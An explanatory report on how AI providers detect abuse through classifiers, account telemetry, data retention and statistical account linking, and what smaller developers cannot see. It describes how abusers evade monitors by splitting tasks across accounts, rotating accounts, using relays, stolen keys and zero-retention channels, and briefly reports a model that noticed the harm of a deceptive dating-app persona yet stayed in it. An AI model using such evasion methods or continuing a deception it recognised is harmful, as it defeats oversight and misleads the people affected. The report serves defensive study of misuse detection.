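# How traffic volume and threat intelligence help AI developers detect abuse, and what small developers miss

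## Judging a message and judging an account

A provider is a company that runs an AI model for others to use, whether or not it built the model. Providers forbid some uses, such as fraud, computer intrusion and covert propaganda, and try to detect customers who break the rules. They can judge each message or conversation on its own, or they can judge an account, or a group of accounts, by behaviour over time. Large providers such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, do both. A small provider can get tools for judging messages fairly easily, but it is much less clear whether it can judge accounts nearly as well.

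A message can look harmless even when the accounts sending it are abusing the model. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives the example of a prompt that begins "You are an expert data analyst combining statistical rigor with deep domain knowledge" and asks for insights based on real data and complete reasoning. The prompt breaks no rule, and many honest businesses have probably written something similar. But when variations of it arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow capability, Anthropic says the pattern points to illicit distillation, which means covertly collecting a model's answers at scale to train a competing model. Someone who read only one copy would have no reason to stop it, because all of the evidence is in the repetition.

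### What a content classifier can catch

A content classifier is a model that decides whether a single message or conversation is allowed. The classifiers described in Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) are Claude models, some of them specially trained for this task. Several run at once alongside the conversation, each detecting one kind of harm. When one flags a conversation, the provider can add instructions that steer the model's answer or, in a narrow set of cases, stop the answer. So a classifier can act before the user receives anything. It also needs no account history, so it works as well on a new user's first message as on a later one.

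Classifiers differ in how much text they take in. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) compared monitors that receive only the current message with monitors that receive the whole conversation up to that point. Neither kind covers more than one conversation, which *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026) identifies as the weakness. The standard monitor in that paper is a language model that scores how suspicious each request is, given its context, from 0 to 1. Such monitors generally do well when the misuse appears in a single context. But an attacker can split a hacking job into harmless-looking subtasks and send them from separate accounts, so that no single context contains the whole job.

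Sometimes the harm is hardly in the text at all. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a China-based app studio that used Claude to build more than 20 dating apps and to play most of the people on them. Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic found more than 4,700 invented personas in conversation with at least 25,000 people, while the studio advertised the service as fully human. The studio's instructions to the model read like those of an ordinary role-play or companion app. Neither the deception nor the money-making was visible from inside any exchange. (In a few sampled exchanges the model's own reasoning did register the harm, and it stayed in persona anyway.)

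The same report also covers researchers who used Claude to redesign toxins. This work can lead to painkillers or to poisons, and a request for one may read exactly like a request for the other. Anthropic concluded that a classifier cannot reliably identify intent in such highly technical fields, and so cannot allow the good uses while blocking the bad ones. This conclusion supports policies that Anthropic favours, which are keeping data and vetting the users of its strongest biology models. But the dating apps are evidence for much the same conclusion, and no such policy is at stake there.

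Blocking a message can still lead investigators to the people behind it. In May 2026, an Anthropic classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have altered the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus in ways that affect how it spreads and escapes immunity. The classifier blocked every related exchange but could not identify who was behind the request. Investigators looked further because the application named a military research institute, and they found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to Claude from regions where Anthropic offers no service.

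### What account-level enforcement adds

Account-level enforcement means judging and acting on an account, or a group of accounts, based on its behaviour over time. It relies on telemetry, which is everything a provider records about use of its service, including content, timing, network address, payment and device details. Anthropic uses hierarchical summarisation, which condenses each interaction into a summary and then analyses the summaries together. This can expose conduct that breaks the rules only in aggregate, such as an automated propaganda operation. Anthropic also compares signs of abuse, such as a sudden spike in an account's activity, with typical patterns of use. If the concern proves justified, the provider can warn the customer or close the account.

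Examining one account is often not enough to detect coordinated abuse, in which one operator or organisation spreads prohibited activity over several accounts or services. Anthropic identified a single operator in the Gaibandha district of Bangladesh who rotated through 29 Claude accounts to produce fake news in Bengali, including at least 1,500 headlines and 300 false stories. If the operator spread the work evenly, each account produced about 50 headlines, which is not unusual for a busy local news site. The operation becomes obvious only when someone compares the accounts.

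Account-level enforcement depends on a history, so it has little to work with when a brand-new account sends one harmful request. It also depends on linking that history to the right user. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) proposes a defence that tracks each user, but acknowledges that this assumes a stable identifier such as an account. A determined adversary could rotate between accounts, although the rotation may produce anomalies that a provider can detect across its platform. Correlating sessions and accounts also requires keeping data about them. According to TechRadar's *Fable enterprise user data won't be retained by Anthropic*, Anthropic introduced 30-day retention for some models for this reason, and then had to reconcile it with the privacy requirements of business customers.

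The other difficulty is timing, because the model has usually answered many of the requests in a pattern by the time the pattern is clear. Bans also do not always last. Anthropic shut down the biologists' platform in May 2026, and its operator was back within days.

Relying on repetition alone could also implicate innocent customers. A software firm that built the data-analyst prompt into a product would legitimately send it tens of thousands of times too. To establish abuse, a developer therefore also needs some sign that supposedly unrelated accounts belong together, or that the answers are going somewhere they should not.

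### Who the abusers are

Providers use terms from computer security to describe the people behind such operations. Threat intelligence is knowledge about hostile actors, their methods and their indicators, gathered to detect them. An indicator is a technical trace of an operation, such as a domain or network address, that others can search for. For the dating apps, Anthropic published web domains, the network address of a relay that carried the operation's traffic, and the internal names of two mobile apps, so that other companies could check their records for them.

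Attribution means naming, with a stated degree of confidence, the person, company or state behind an operation. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two clusters of accounts that OpenAI could attribute to different degrees. OpenAI judged that the operators of the first were "likely" part of a social media team at a private Chinese technology company with provincial government clients. It judged that the second cluster likely supported the interests of the Chinese Communist Party, but could not establish which institution its operators belonged to. OpenAI banned both clusters, which shows that a provider can act on conduct without knowing who is responsible. Attribution may be getting harder. Investigators used to treat technical sophistication as a clue to who was behind an attack, but Anthropic no longer considers it reliable because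 AI lets lone individuals run campaigns that once took a skilled team.

The published cases fall into four main groups, which want rather different things from a model:

- State-linked groups want labour for espionage and propaganda. One Russian-speaking espionage group used AI agents to rebuild its malware whenever a security product detected it.
- Criminals want speed and fluent prose. The scammers in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) used ChatGPT to write messages that might be more engaging and sound less obviously foreign.
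- Commercial influence firms want a production line whose output they can sell. An operator in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) had Claude decide when more than 100 social media accounts should like, share or comment on posts, on behalf of clients in several countries.
- Rival labs want the answers themselves, as training data.

The boundaries are loose. The Chinese company with provincial clients was arguably both a commercial firm and an arm of the state, and Anthropic's cases also include spyware vendors and individuals with political motives. The list is also selective, because Anthropic states that it published the most notable and novel cases rather than typical ones, and it could not include operations it missed.

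OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) counts just over 40 networks that the company had disrupted and reported since February 2024. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it had banned in the year to March 2026 for breaking its rules on cyber activity. Both companies were searching for a very small number of accounts among millions.

### Traffic, investigators and outside intelligence

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page lists detection tools, the enforcement team, intelligence partners and open sources as the starting points for its cases. These reflect three separate advantages that a large developer may have over a small one.

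Traffic from many customers gives a provider a firm idea of what normal use looks like and a better chance of seeing enough of an operation to notice that its parts resemble each other. In the data-analyst case, the hundreds of accounts could be compared only because they were all on one company's service.

Investigators determine what a pattern means, such as whether tens of thousands of similar prompts come from a rival lab or a popular product. Anthropic describes its intelligence programme as a safety net for harms that its standard large-scale detection does not catch, so even a company with enormous traffic does not expect automated tools to be enough.

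Outside intelligence is information the provider gets from other companies, governments and public sources. Anthropic checks its own records against industry reporting and watches forums and messaging platforms where abusers gather. In some of the distillation cases, partners who had seen the same actors on their own platforms corroborated Anthropic's findings.

A large company has all three advantages, so its successes do not by themselves show which one led to them. If most discoveries depend on traffic volume, a small developer cannot afford to copy them, but if most begin with a tip, it may only need to receive the same tips.

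The gap in volume is very large. ChatGPT has more than 1.2 billion weekly users, over 100 million of them paying, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026). Google's chief executive said its Gemini app has reached one billion users, according to Associated Press' *Google misses revenue expectations, Alphabet stock sinks in early after-hours trading* (2026). That figure is monthly, according to TVN24's *Globalny fenomen. Ponad miliard każdego tygodnia*, so it is not directly comparable with OpenAI's weekly one.

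Anthropic disclosed about 40 million customers when it went public in November 2026, without separating consumers from businesses. But user counts are only a rough guide to traffic. Mediasat puts Anthropic's latest quarterly revenue at $17 billion and OpenAI's at $10 billion, which suggests that Anthropic's far fewer customers each use its models much more than OpenAI's do, or at least pay much more for them.

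Public user counts are scarce for smaller developers. The AI search company Perplexity reported more than 100 million monthly users in April 2026, which is still not small for the purposes of detection. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* describes a hypothetical provider with tens of thousands of users, and ChatGPT has more than ten thousand times as many.

### Three kinds of small developer

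A small developer is a company with few users and little or no investigations staff. The term covers businesses in quite different positions.

A small lab that trains a model and serves it to its own customers can record whatever its service handles, much as a large provider can, but it has less traffic to record.

When an app is built on a larger company's model, the app's owner can know the individual users, but the model provider receives their requests in one stream and may be unable to tell them apart. Anthropic's *API safeguards tools* therefore advises app owners to store an identifier with each request they pass on, and to consider giving each user one too, so that they can trace a violation to a person. This arrangement depends on the app's owner being honest, unlike the dating-app studio.

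Anyone can download an open-weight model and use it without the developer seeing it. When another company hosts the model, only the host has telemetry. When abusers run the model on their own machines, no provider has any. OpenAI has reported that China's strategy for covert online operations emphasises locally deployed Chinese models of this type.

Small developers matter here partly because organised abusers do not reliably keep to the largest services. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that an operation may use different AI models at different stages of its work. The dating-app studio used Claude for conversation, a small model from another company to suggest replies for its human workers, and a third model for pictures. The biologists' platform sent a competitor's model the requests that Claude would refuse. A small developer may therefore host one part of an operation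 while the rest runs on other companies' servers, and that part may look entirely ordinary.

A small developer that lacks investigators can hire them, and others can email it a list of indicators. Traffic is harder to share because most of it consists of other people's private conversations.

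## What a provider can record, and what it cannot see

The kinds of telemetry a provider collects differ a good deal in how much they reveal and how easily an abuser can fake them.

### The signals

Prompts and answers reveal the most, because they show directly what the customer is doing and often who the customer is. One researcher told Claude that their work on venom toxins belonged to a state-supported programme, which is how Anthropic learned of the connection.

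Timing covers when requests arrive, how quickly they follow one another and what else is happening at the time. Xiaomi, a Chinese phone maker that also trains AI models, offered developers a free trial of its MiMo-V2-Pro model and then extended it. Most of Xiaomi's illicit requests to Claude began just as the trial was ending. Because of this timing, Anthropic suspects that Xiaomi ran the trial partly to collect developers' conversations, which it could replay through Claude.

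Request metadata is the technical information sent with a message, such as which model the customer chose, which tools the model may use and which program sent the request. Coding tools often leave recognisable strings in it. According to Anthropic, the Chinese lab DeepSeek searched its own users' requests for such strings to identify people using particular coding tools.

A network address gives a rough location and the name of the company that runs the connection, so a provider can often tell a home line from a rented server. But the address is weak evidence of where a person is. For example, a researcher studying bird flu used a rented server in the United States to reach Claude from a region where Anthropic offers no service.

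A provider can record device details, such as the browser, operating system and language settings, only when a person uses the provider's own app or website. Requests made through an API, the interface that lets a customer's software call the model, come from the customer's server, so the provider doesn't see the user's device details.

A payment card links an account to a bank that has normally checked the cardholder's identity. But the networks that carry out illicit distillation pay with stolen cards, or with virtual cards, which are card numbers issued for online use. Sign-up details are even easier to invent. The bird flu researcher registered using a privacy-focused email service and an automatically generated username. Many harmless customers do the same, so this suggests abuse only when combined with other signs.

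Identity checks are the most intrusive signal, and Anthropic reserves them for suspicious accounts. When its systems detect signs of resale, or of use from unsupported countries such as China, Russia and Iran, they can require the user to verify their identity. Anthropic bans accounts that fail. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* advises companies that build apps on its models to make users register and log in, and says that asking for a credit card or identity card reduces the risk further. A passed check does not prove that the person who was verified is the one using the session. One criminal group in Anthropic's report lured victims to imitation verification pages, let them complete a genuine check with another service and then took over the verified session.

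### How long the record lasts

Providers usually keep content for up to 30 days. OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs of API use for up to 30 days by default, and longer if the law requires it or if OpenAI needs them to protect its services or other people from harm. The logs may contain prompts, answers and the results of content classifiers. OpenAI keeps no such log for audio transcription. If a customer saves conversations through one of its API features, OpenAI stores them until the customer deletes them.

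Anthropic's *Covered Models* sets a default minimum retention period of 30 days for the company's strongest models. Anthropic then deletes the text unless it is part of a safety investigation or the law requires the company to keep it. In November 2026, the list of these models included Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2.

These retention periods apply to content. OpenAI puts account information, usage statistics and billing records in a separate category called system data. A provider needs at least some of this data for as long as it has the customer. If an operation runs for six months and nothing in it is flagged early, most of its transcripts will be deleted before it ends, and the account and payment records may be all that remains of the first few months.

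### Who sees what

The same model can reach users by several routes, and the route largely determines which signals the provider gets.

| How the model is offered | Who can identify the individual user | What the model's provider can record | What the provider misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| The provider's own chat app | The provider | Text, timing, network address, device, sign-up and payment details | The real person behind a false identity |
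| Direct API | The business customer | Text, timing, request metadata, the customer's server address and billing details | The people who use the customer's software |
| Cloud marketplace | The cloud company knows the customer, and the customer knows its users | Whatever the cloud company passes on or lets it analyse | Most sign-up and payment details |
| App built on another company's API | The app's owner | One stream of requests under the app's account, plus user identifiers if the owner sends them | Which requests belong together, if there are no identifiers |
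| Model-routing service | The routing service, or the app that uses it | The requests routed to its own models | What the same user asks of other companies' models |
| Downloadable weights | The company that hosts the model, or nobody | Nothing, unless the developer also hosts the model | All use on other people's machines |

Cloud marketplaces are the hardest of these to assess. When Anthropic released Fable 5, customers of Bedrock, the marketplace run by Amazon's cloud business AWS, could use the model only after choosing a setting that allowed AWS to keep their data and share it with the model's provider. However, Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* says that data retained through Bedrock stays in AWS. Both can be true if Anthropic's systems analyse the data inside AWS, but an outsider cannot tell how much text Anthropic's investigators can read. Amazon also offers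 a separate product, Claude Platform on AWS, for which Anthropic handles the retained data itself, so two customers using the same model through AWS could have their conversations held by different firms.

A model-routing service takes requests from many apps and forwards each one to a model from one of several companies. An operation like the dating-app studio's would look like a separate customer to each model company, but a router carrying all of its requests could see that they came from one place. Routers may not check for this, however. According to Anthropic, some apps or routing services have misused their position by logging their users' conversations with Claude and selling the records, which the Chinese company SenseTime bought from third-party data vendors.

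### The hashed end-user identifier

OpenAI asks app owners to send a "safety identifier" with each request, a string of characters that stands for one user of the app. It recommends making the string by hashing the person's username or email address. Hashing always turns the same input into the same output but is hard to reverse, so OpenAI can see that 400 requests came from one person without learning that person's name. For people who have not logged in, the app can send a session identifier instead.

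Without identifiers for an app's users, OpenAI can still read each message, but it cannot easily tell whether 400 suspicious questions came from one determined person or 400 curious ones. The network addresses and device details that might distinguish these cases stay with the app's owner.

Identifiers also affect whom a provider can punish. If an app sends them, OpenAI may withdraw access from one offending user, after human review and warnings, and leave the rest of the organisation alone. When it detects a violation with high confidence, OpenAI blocks the identifier from its models, and its documentation for GPT-5 warned that it could not reverse such a block. App owners therefore have a selfish reason to send identifiers, since one bad user could otherwise get their whole service cut off. But OpenAI recommends identifiers without requiring them. The app must also send the same value each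 time it opens a new session or uses a different API, or OpenAI can't link the user's activity. Routing services can pass the identifier along, and Vercel's accepts it on requests to OpenAI's models.

A hash gives only limited privacy. Anyone with a list of email addresses can hash them all and search for matches, unless the app mixes in a secret value first. The app's owner also decides what the field contains, so it can expose a dishonest user if the owner is honest, but it can't expose a dishonest owner.

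### Zero data retention

Zero data retention means the provider does not keep a customer's prompts and answers. OpenAI offers it to approved customers, who then become responsible for making sure their users follow the rules.

The provider can still run classifiers on each request as it passes through, but it can no longer go back and compare texts. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) acknowledges that the company's existing checks for these customers judge every interaction separately. OpenAI can still restrict a user or an organisation whose suspicious cyber activity passes certain thresholds. This helps when classifiers flag individual requests, but not when an attacker splits a job into pieces that all look innocent, because none of them is flagged.

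In a simpler example from Anthropic, someone sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping one will work. A provider that discards each attempt right after answering may never notice the series.

The biologists' platform is an example of what zero data retention can hide. It sent its users' requests through a service with zero data retention, and after Anthropic's bans those users continued to reach Claude through partners with the same arrangement. The platform's developers were less careful with their own work, using Claude through resellers and fake accounts that were outside the zero-retention channel. There they referred to academic researchers as customers and complained, in effect, about Anthropic's biology classifiers. Anthropic probably learned a fair part of what it knows about the platform from this activity.

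Keeping everything would remove this blind spot, but many customers have good reasons to refuse. Many businesses in regulated industries struggled to accept Anthropic's 30-day rule when it took effect in June 2026, and *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* lists some of their reasons. Laws and professional rules tightly restrict who may read privileged legal documents, drug-safety reports or financial information that is not yet public. A company that lets another firm store such material may also have to notify all its own customers and rewrite its contracts. Thieves can also steal any stored conversation, and courts can demand it.

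Anthropic's safeguards reduce the risk from its own staff. By default, no employee can read retained conversations, and a small group of approved reviewers can open them only in certain cases, such as when an automated system flags them. Anthropic logs every access, and the reviewers cannot alter the log. A bank may reasonably trust these safeguards and still be unable to agree to retention, because its regulator cares where the data is.

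Both companies are now trying to monitor traffic over time without holding the text. Under Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, the customer can store conversations in its own cloud account. Anthropic's automated systems analyse a rolling window of these conversations and send any warnings to the customer, whose staff review them. OpenAI's Private Safety Processing works similarly, except that OpenAI also receives the category and severity of each alert and can use these to decide whether to act. OpenAI's version seems better suited to catching abuse by the customer, since a warning sent only to the abuser would achieve little. In their announcements, neither company explains whether its systems can compare one customer's stored traffic with another's, which a provider would have to do to find one operator behind several organisations.

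The gap has partly reopened because Anthropic is allowing eligible customers to use Fable 5.2 with zero data retention for their own internal applications until the new system is ready. OpenAI reserves the right to withdraw zero data retention from a particular customer, for particular models, when it needs to investigate or prevent severe risks.

### Stolen API keys

An API key is a secret string that a customer's software sends with each request so that the provider knows which account to bill. Anyone who has the key can use the account. Anthropic points out that a thief can sell the key or use the model for free, and can also avoid being identified, because the provider's records attribute the thief's activity to the key's rightful owner.

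A French-speaking activist who attacked European political parties, media and think-tanks in the spring of 2026 used only stolen keys for a month. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group known for stealing data and demanding payment, used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain. The thieves took the keys from customers' systems. In some of the cases Anthropic describes, the owners had exposed their own keys in public code or mobile apps.

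Nearly every signal looks legitimate in such a case. A genuine company opened the account, the card is valid and the history may go back years. The new requests may differ from the owner's in timing, network address and subject, but those differences are hard to notice on an account that already handles large and varied traffic. The customer may well be the first to notice, when the bill arrives.

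Data retention protects customers as well as the public. Anthropic argues that stolen business credentials are difficult to detect unless someone can monitor traffic for abnormal behaviour, so a company that insists on zero retention gives up some of that protection.

### Proxy resellers

A proxy reseller sells access to a model through accounts it controls, which hides the real user from the provider. Many of its customers live where the provider offers no service.

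Anthropic found one such account while investigating a grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox and mpox. The applicants planned experiments with live viruses at a state-associated laboratory to identify genes that shut down part of the host's immune defence. The account's operator had opened it shortly before with a randomly generated email address and ran it through servers in the United States that concealed its origin. The operator logged in through proxies that a banned group of accounts had also used.

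The account turned out to be a reseller's relay. More than a dozen unrelated customers used it to exchange tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. One of them produced the grant application in about an hour. The classifiers did not block it, because the proposal focused on weakening the virus and had legitimate uses.

Several people used this account, so its overall behaviour did not describe any one of them. The virologist's hour of work was a small part of the account's history, and a summary of the whole could easily have missed it. The sign-up details and shared proxies were good grounds for suspicion even before anyone read any of the text. A provider can therefore often tell that an account is a relay, and close it for that reason, while learning almost nothing about who was using it. In this case, the text of the application gave some indication of who that was.

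Some resellers also collect data. Anthropic believes that MiniMax, another Chinese AI company, used a shell company to set up a reseller and collect conversations with American models. Part of its evidence is that the service offered only models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and none of MiniMax's own.

### Moonshot's and DeepSeek's users

In September 2026 Anthropic reported that two AI companies had been relaying their customers' requests to Claude. Moonshot AI, the Beijing company that makes the Kimi models, forwarded requests to Claude and showed users the answers as if Kimi had written them. In one ten-day period it relayed almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 fraudulent accounts, most of which appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. DeepSeek did the same with requests from selected users of outside coding tools. According to Anthropic, both companies also saved exchanges to train their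 own models, as part of distillation campaigns that involved millions of exchanges.

Moonshot declined to comment and DeepSeek did not respond to a request made outside business hours, according to NDTV Profit's *Moonshot Secretly Routed User Requests Through Claude, Anthropic Says*. China's Commerce Ministry had recently said that American accusations of industrial-scale distillation had no factual or legal basis.

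The Chinese authorities apparently took the relaying more seriously. The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic* cited people with knowledge of an investigation of the two companies by the country's internet regulator. According to The Standard's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI face Beijing's probe over potential data leaks*, officials visited both companies to interview executives and staff because they were concerned that military, police and corporate information had reached the United States. Stan's *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named* (2026) noted on September 22 that the regulator had decided on no penalty and that neither company had commented publicly. Anthropic's report prompted the investigation, so the investigation does not confirm the relaying. The evidence is still Anthropic's own records, and Anthropic competes with both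 companies.

If this description is accurate, each provider had only half of the information. Moonshot knew its customers' accounts, while Anthropic received those customers' prompts through thousands of fraudulent accounts. An abusive Kimi user's prompt would have appeared in Anthropic's records as one more request from a fraudulent account, and banning that account would not have affected the user.

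Users' messages were revealing on their own. One user, who Anthropic believes was probably affiliated with the Chinese military, uploaded surveillance data on one person from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu. A DeepSeek user exposed working login details for a Russian government database. Engineers building a case-management system for a Chinese police force sent their work to DeepSeek, and the work ended up with an American company.

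None of these people had chosen to deal with Anthropic, yet its investigators could examine their requests closely enough to describe them publicly. Anthropic regards this kind of access as valuable for defence and expects AI providers to see threats that governments cannot. The people under surveillance in Chengdu had even less say than the users, and they could not use a privacy setting or a zero-retention contract.

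## How separate accounts are linked to one operator

Account linking means inferring that separate accounts have the same operator. Most of what providers know about coordinated abuse depends on it. Moonshot's 5,380 relay accounts, for example, sent fewer than six requests a day each on average, so an investigator who examined them one at a time would have seen light users, and only the group looked strange. A mistaken link can also cause several innocent people to lose their accounts at once.

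### From shared details to a ban

Anthropic and OpenAI publish little about the software they use to link accounts. Their case reports, and the way statisticians match records in other fields, suggest a process roughly like this:

1. The provider collects attributes that could connect accounts, such as cards, network addresses, request metadata, hours of activity and the wording of prompts. It has to tidy them first, so that two prompts that differ only in a customer's name count as the same template.
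2. Software compares accounts in pairs. A service with a million accounts has about 500 billion pairs, which is too many to compare in detail, so the software normally looks only at accounts that already share some fairly rare value.
3. The software weighs each match. A shared card counts for much more than a shared country.
4. It joins strongly matched pairs into clusters. If account A matches B and B matches C, it needs a rule for whether A and C belong together even though they share nothing directly.
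5. An investigator reviews the cluster by hand, looks for an innocent explanation, and splits or merges groups where the software got them wrong.
6. The provider acts on the whole cluster at once. Closing a few accounts would warn the operator, who could move the work to the others.

When proxy resellers run networks of fake accounts, Anthropic tries to attribute the activity to an organisation so that it can act against all of that organisation's accounts, rather than banning accounts one at a time.

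Manual review is difficult partly because "one operator" can mean several things. OpenAI banned accounts that used infrastructure related to two Chinese hacking groups, known in the security industry as Keyhole Panda and Vixen Panda. The activity came from the same networks but fell into separate subsets, with some accounts doing research and modifying scripts while others set up servers and built software. In another case, which resembled North Korean schemes to place IT workers in foreign companies under false identities, OpenAI distinguished a core group from probable contractors. The probable contractors had used their accounts to draft what looked like messages asking the core group about pay. Comparing cards or addresses would not have revealed this connection.

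Anthropic's link between the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates was looser. They had their own tools and ways of working, but Anthropic treated them as one operation because their approaches and objectives were similar. This may well be right, but it is a judgement about an organisation and would be weak grounds for closing an account that had done nothing wrong itself.

Developers have to keep linking accounts after they ban an operator. OpenAI banned a Philippine marketing company's accounts for mass-producing political comments, and believes the company then tried several times to return. It recognised these attempts from technical and behavioural indicators.

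### The weight of a match

Statisticians worked out how to weigh matches when they needed to join up census and medical records, and Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter set out the general theory in 1969. Each attribute on which two accounts match receives a weight:

weight = log₂(m/u)

Here m is the chance that two accounts of one operator share a value, and u is the chance that two unrelated accounts do. A weight of 1 doubles the odds that the accounts have the same operator, and a weight of 10 multiplies them by about a thousand. The weights can be added if the signals are independent, meaning that two accounts that share one signal are no more likely to share another.

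Suppose, using invented numbers, a service has a million accounts and one abusive operator controls 32 of them. Those 32 accounts form 496 of the roughly 500 billion possible pairs, so before any evidence is considered, the chance that a random pair belongs to the operator is about one in a billion. The software then finds two accounts that match on three things, one of which is the exit of a VPN, a service that sends many customers' traffic to the internet through the same servers.

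| What the two accounts share | m | u | m/u | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment card | 0.3 | 0.000001 | 300,000 | 18.2 |
| VPN exit | 0.5 | 0.01 | 50 | 5.6 |
| Near-identical prompt template | 0.8 | 0.0001 | 8,000 | 13.0 |

The three ratios multiply to 120 billion. With prior odds of one in a billion, the odds that the accounts have the same operator are about 120 to 1.

A shared card and VPN exit alone would not be enough to link two accounts. Their ratios multiply to 15 million, which leaves odds of 0.015, or about 67 to 1 against a common operator. If one unrelated pair in a million shares a card, then half a million unrelated pairs on this service do, and about 5,000 of them also share a VPN exit. Only about 74 of the operator's pairs match on both. Requiring the same prompt template as well leaves about 60 of the operator's pairs and, on average, 0.5 unrelated pairs.

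The other pairs of signals are not enough to show that one operator runs the accounts either. A shared card and prompt template give odds of 2.4 to 1 in favor of a single operator, and a shared VPN exit and prompt template give odds of 2,500 to 1 against.

A failure to match is also evidence, though often weak, with a weight of log₂((1−m)/(1−u)). In this example, having different cards subtracts only half a point from a pair of accounts' score, because even the operator's own accounts usually have different cards. Having different prompt templates subtracts 2.3 points, because the operator tends to reuse them. An operator who uses a new virtual card for every account therefore removes the strongest evidence in the table but adds little evidence that the accounts are unrelated.

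### What a larger service changes

A provider has to estimate u from its own customers, and it needs many of them. A service with 2,000 accounts has about two million pairs, so at the example's rate of one chance match per million pairs, it would expect two chance matches on a card. If five colleagues pay with one company card, they add ten matching pairs and make the estimate useless. A provider with a million accounts would expect about half a million chance matches. That is enough to estimate u separately for different countries or VPN companies, and to check whether people who share one attribute tend to share others.

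However, the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of accounts. If the service in the example grows to ten million accounts, it has a hundred times as many pairs. If the operator still has 32 accounts and each u stays the same, about 50 innocent pairs would match on all three signals, compared with 60 of the operator's pairs. The odds that a matching pair belongs to the operator would fall from 120 to 1 to roughly 1.2 to 1.

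The real effect is probably milder, because some values of u fall as a service grows. For example, a family in Brazil does not share its card with more people when the provider gains customers in Japan. But customers of a popular VPN may well keep sharing its exits at the same rate, so a large provider still needs rarer signals, or more of them, to be as sure as a small one about any one pair of accounts.

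### Linking accounts by what they ask

An operator can buy new cards and addresses, but accounts working on the same job still tend to send similar requests. Anthropic built an early system, Clio, around this pattern and described it in December 2024. A Claude model extracted features such as the topic from each conversation. Clio then grouped conversations with similar meanings, gave each group a title and summary that left out private details, and arranged the groups in a hierarchy that analysts could browse.

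Anthropic intended Clio partly for studying how people use Claude without reading their conversations, but in late September 2024 it also exposed a network of automated accounts. The accounts used similarly structured prompts to write spam meant to influence search engine rankings. Anthropic removed the network because the coordinated behaviour broke its rules, even though no single conversation did. Anthropic did not let Clio's results trigger bans automatically, because some results would be wrong.

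In *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, Khilar (2026) examined what a provider could learn from prompts alone if cards, addresses and devices gave no links between accounts. Khilar added a simulated campaign of 50 accounts to WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. Each simulated account sent about as many prompts as an ordinary user, so none stood out by volume.

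The monitor represents the meaning of each prompt as numbers and combines them into a numerical summary of each account's topics. It compares these summaries with normal traffic from the previous four weeks and searches for accounts that differ from normal in the same way. Even in a week without abuse, some group of accounts will look more coordinated than the rest, perhaps because students have the same homework. The monitor therefore raises an alarm only if the group that looks most coordinated stands out more than such groups did in nearly all the earlier weeks.

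In a test on 17 weeks of conversations not used to design it, the monitor caught simple campaigns in 86% to 100% of weeks and raised false alarms in about 2%. Khilar tested methods that judged one account at a time on earlier data, and they caught almost nothing. When the campaign's accounts also sent ordinary prompts, only one of the three main detectors still worked, catching these campaigns in 50% to 96% of weeks. That detector measured only whether accounts' behavior changed together, not how unusual each account was.

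Some campaigns escaped every detector, but when Khilar trained small models on the answers those campaigns collected, the models improved at most 42% as much as they did with answers from an easily detected campaign.

An alarm can also reveal a campaign without identifying most of its accounts. In one set of tests, nearly all the flagged accounts belonged to the campaign, but they made up only 12% to 31% of it. The simulated campaign supplied between 14% and 50% of all the accounts in a test, whereas 50 accounts on a service with 100,000 would be 0.05%. When the campaign's share was 2.5% or less, Khilar found no detector that was both sensitive and reliable. In some of these larger tests, the campaign's accounts as a group were still distinctive enough to trigger an alarm, but the software could no longer tell which accounts they were.

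Combining prompts with other evidence worked much better. If cards or addresses had already identified 30% of the campaign's accounts, a search for accounts with related prompts recovered 96% to 100% of them. Khilar set the test's thresholds knowing the answers and told the software how large the campaign was, so a real provider should expect worse results. Still, the test suggests that investigators could use reused cards to find the first few accounts and prompts to find the rest.

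Relayed traffic is harder to link to one operator. When a company forwards its own users' requests, as Anthropic says Moonshot and DeepSeek did, the prompts may be statistically identical to those of ordinary customers because ordinary people wrote them. In that case, a monitor that checks only prompts could not distinguish relayed requests from direct ones.

Investigators used to find coordinated social media accounts by looking for the same text or links. *TeleTwin* (2026), which models discussion on Telegram during crises, notes that a language model can now make every message in a campaign a separate paraphrase or translation. Comparing meanings, as Khilar does, should be less affected by this than comparing words. AI providers may also be better placed than social networks to spot these campaigns, because they receive the instruction to paraphrase.

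Much coordination is still crude. *Crude, Commercial, and Self-Referential* (2026) examined 734,173 coordinated accounts involved in Chinese-language activity on the Japanese-language part of the social network X, and found that X had suspended 96.79% of them. Most of the activity was commercial, and political claims made up only 0.038% of the posts. Outside researchers could recognise these accounts as coordinated, so the suspension rate doesn't show how many better-disguised accounts X misses.

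### Innocent people who match

Shared connections are the simplest cause of false links between accounts. If 200 people in an office reach a chatbot through one network address, their accounts form 19,900 matching pairs. One of these people may also share a payment card with a relative who uses a VPN at home, through an exit address shared with thousands of strangers. Software that treats every match as a link will group all of them together, and if one is a criminal, the whole group may look like a criminal operation. Research data has the same problem. Khilar had to treat each network address in WildChat as one account, which merges everyone who shares it.

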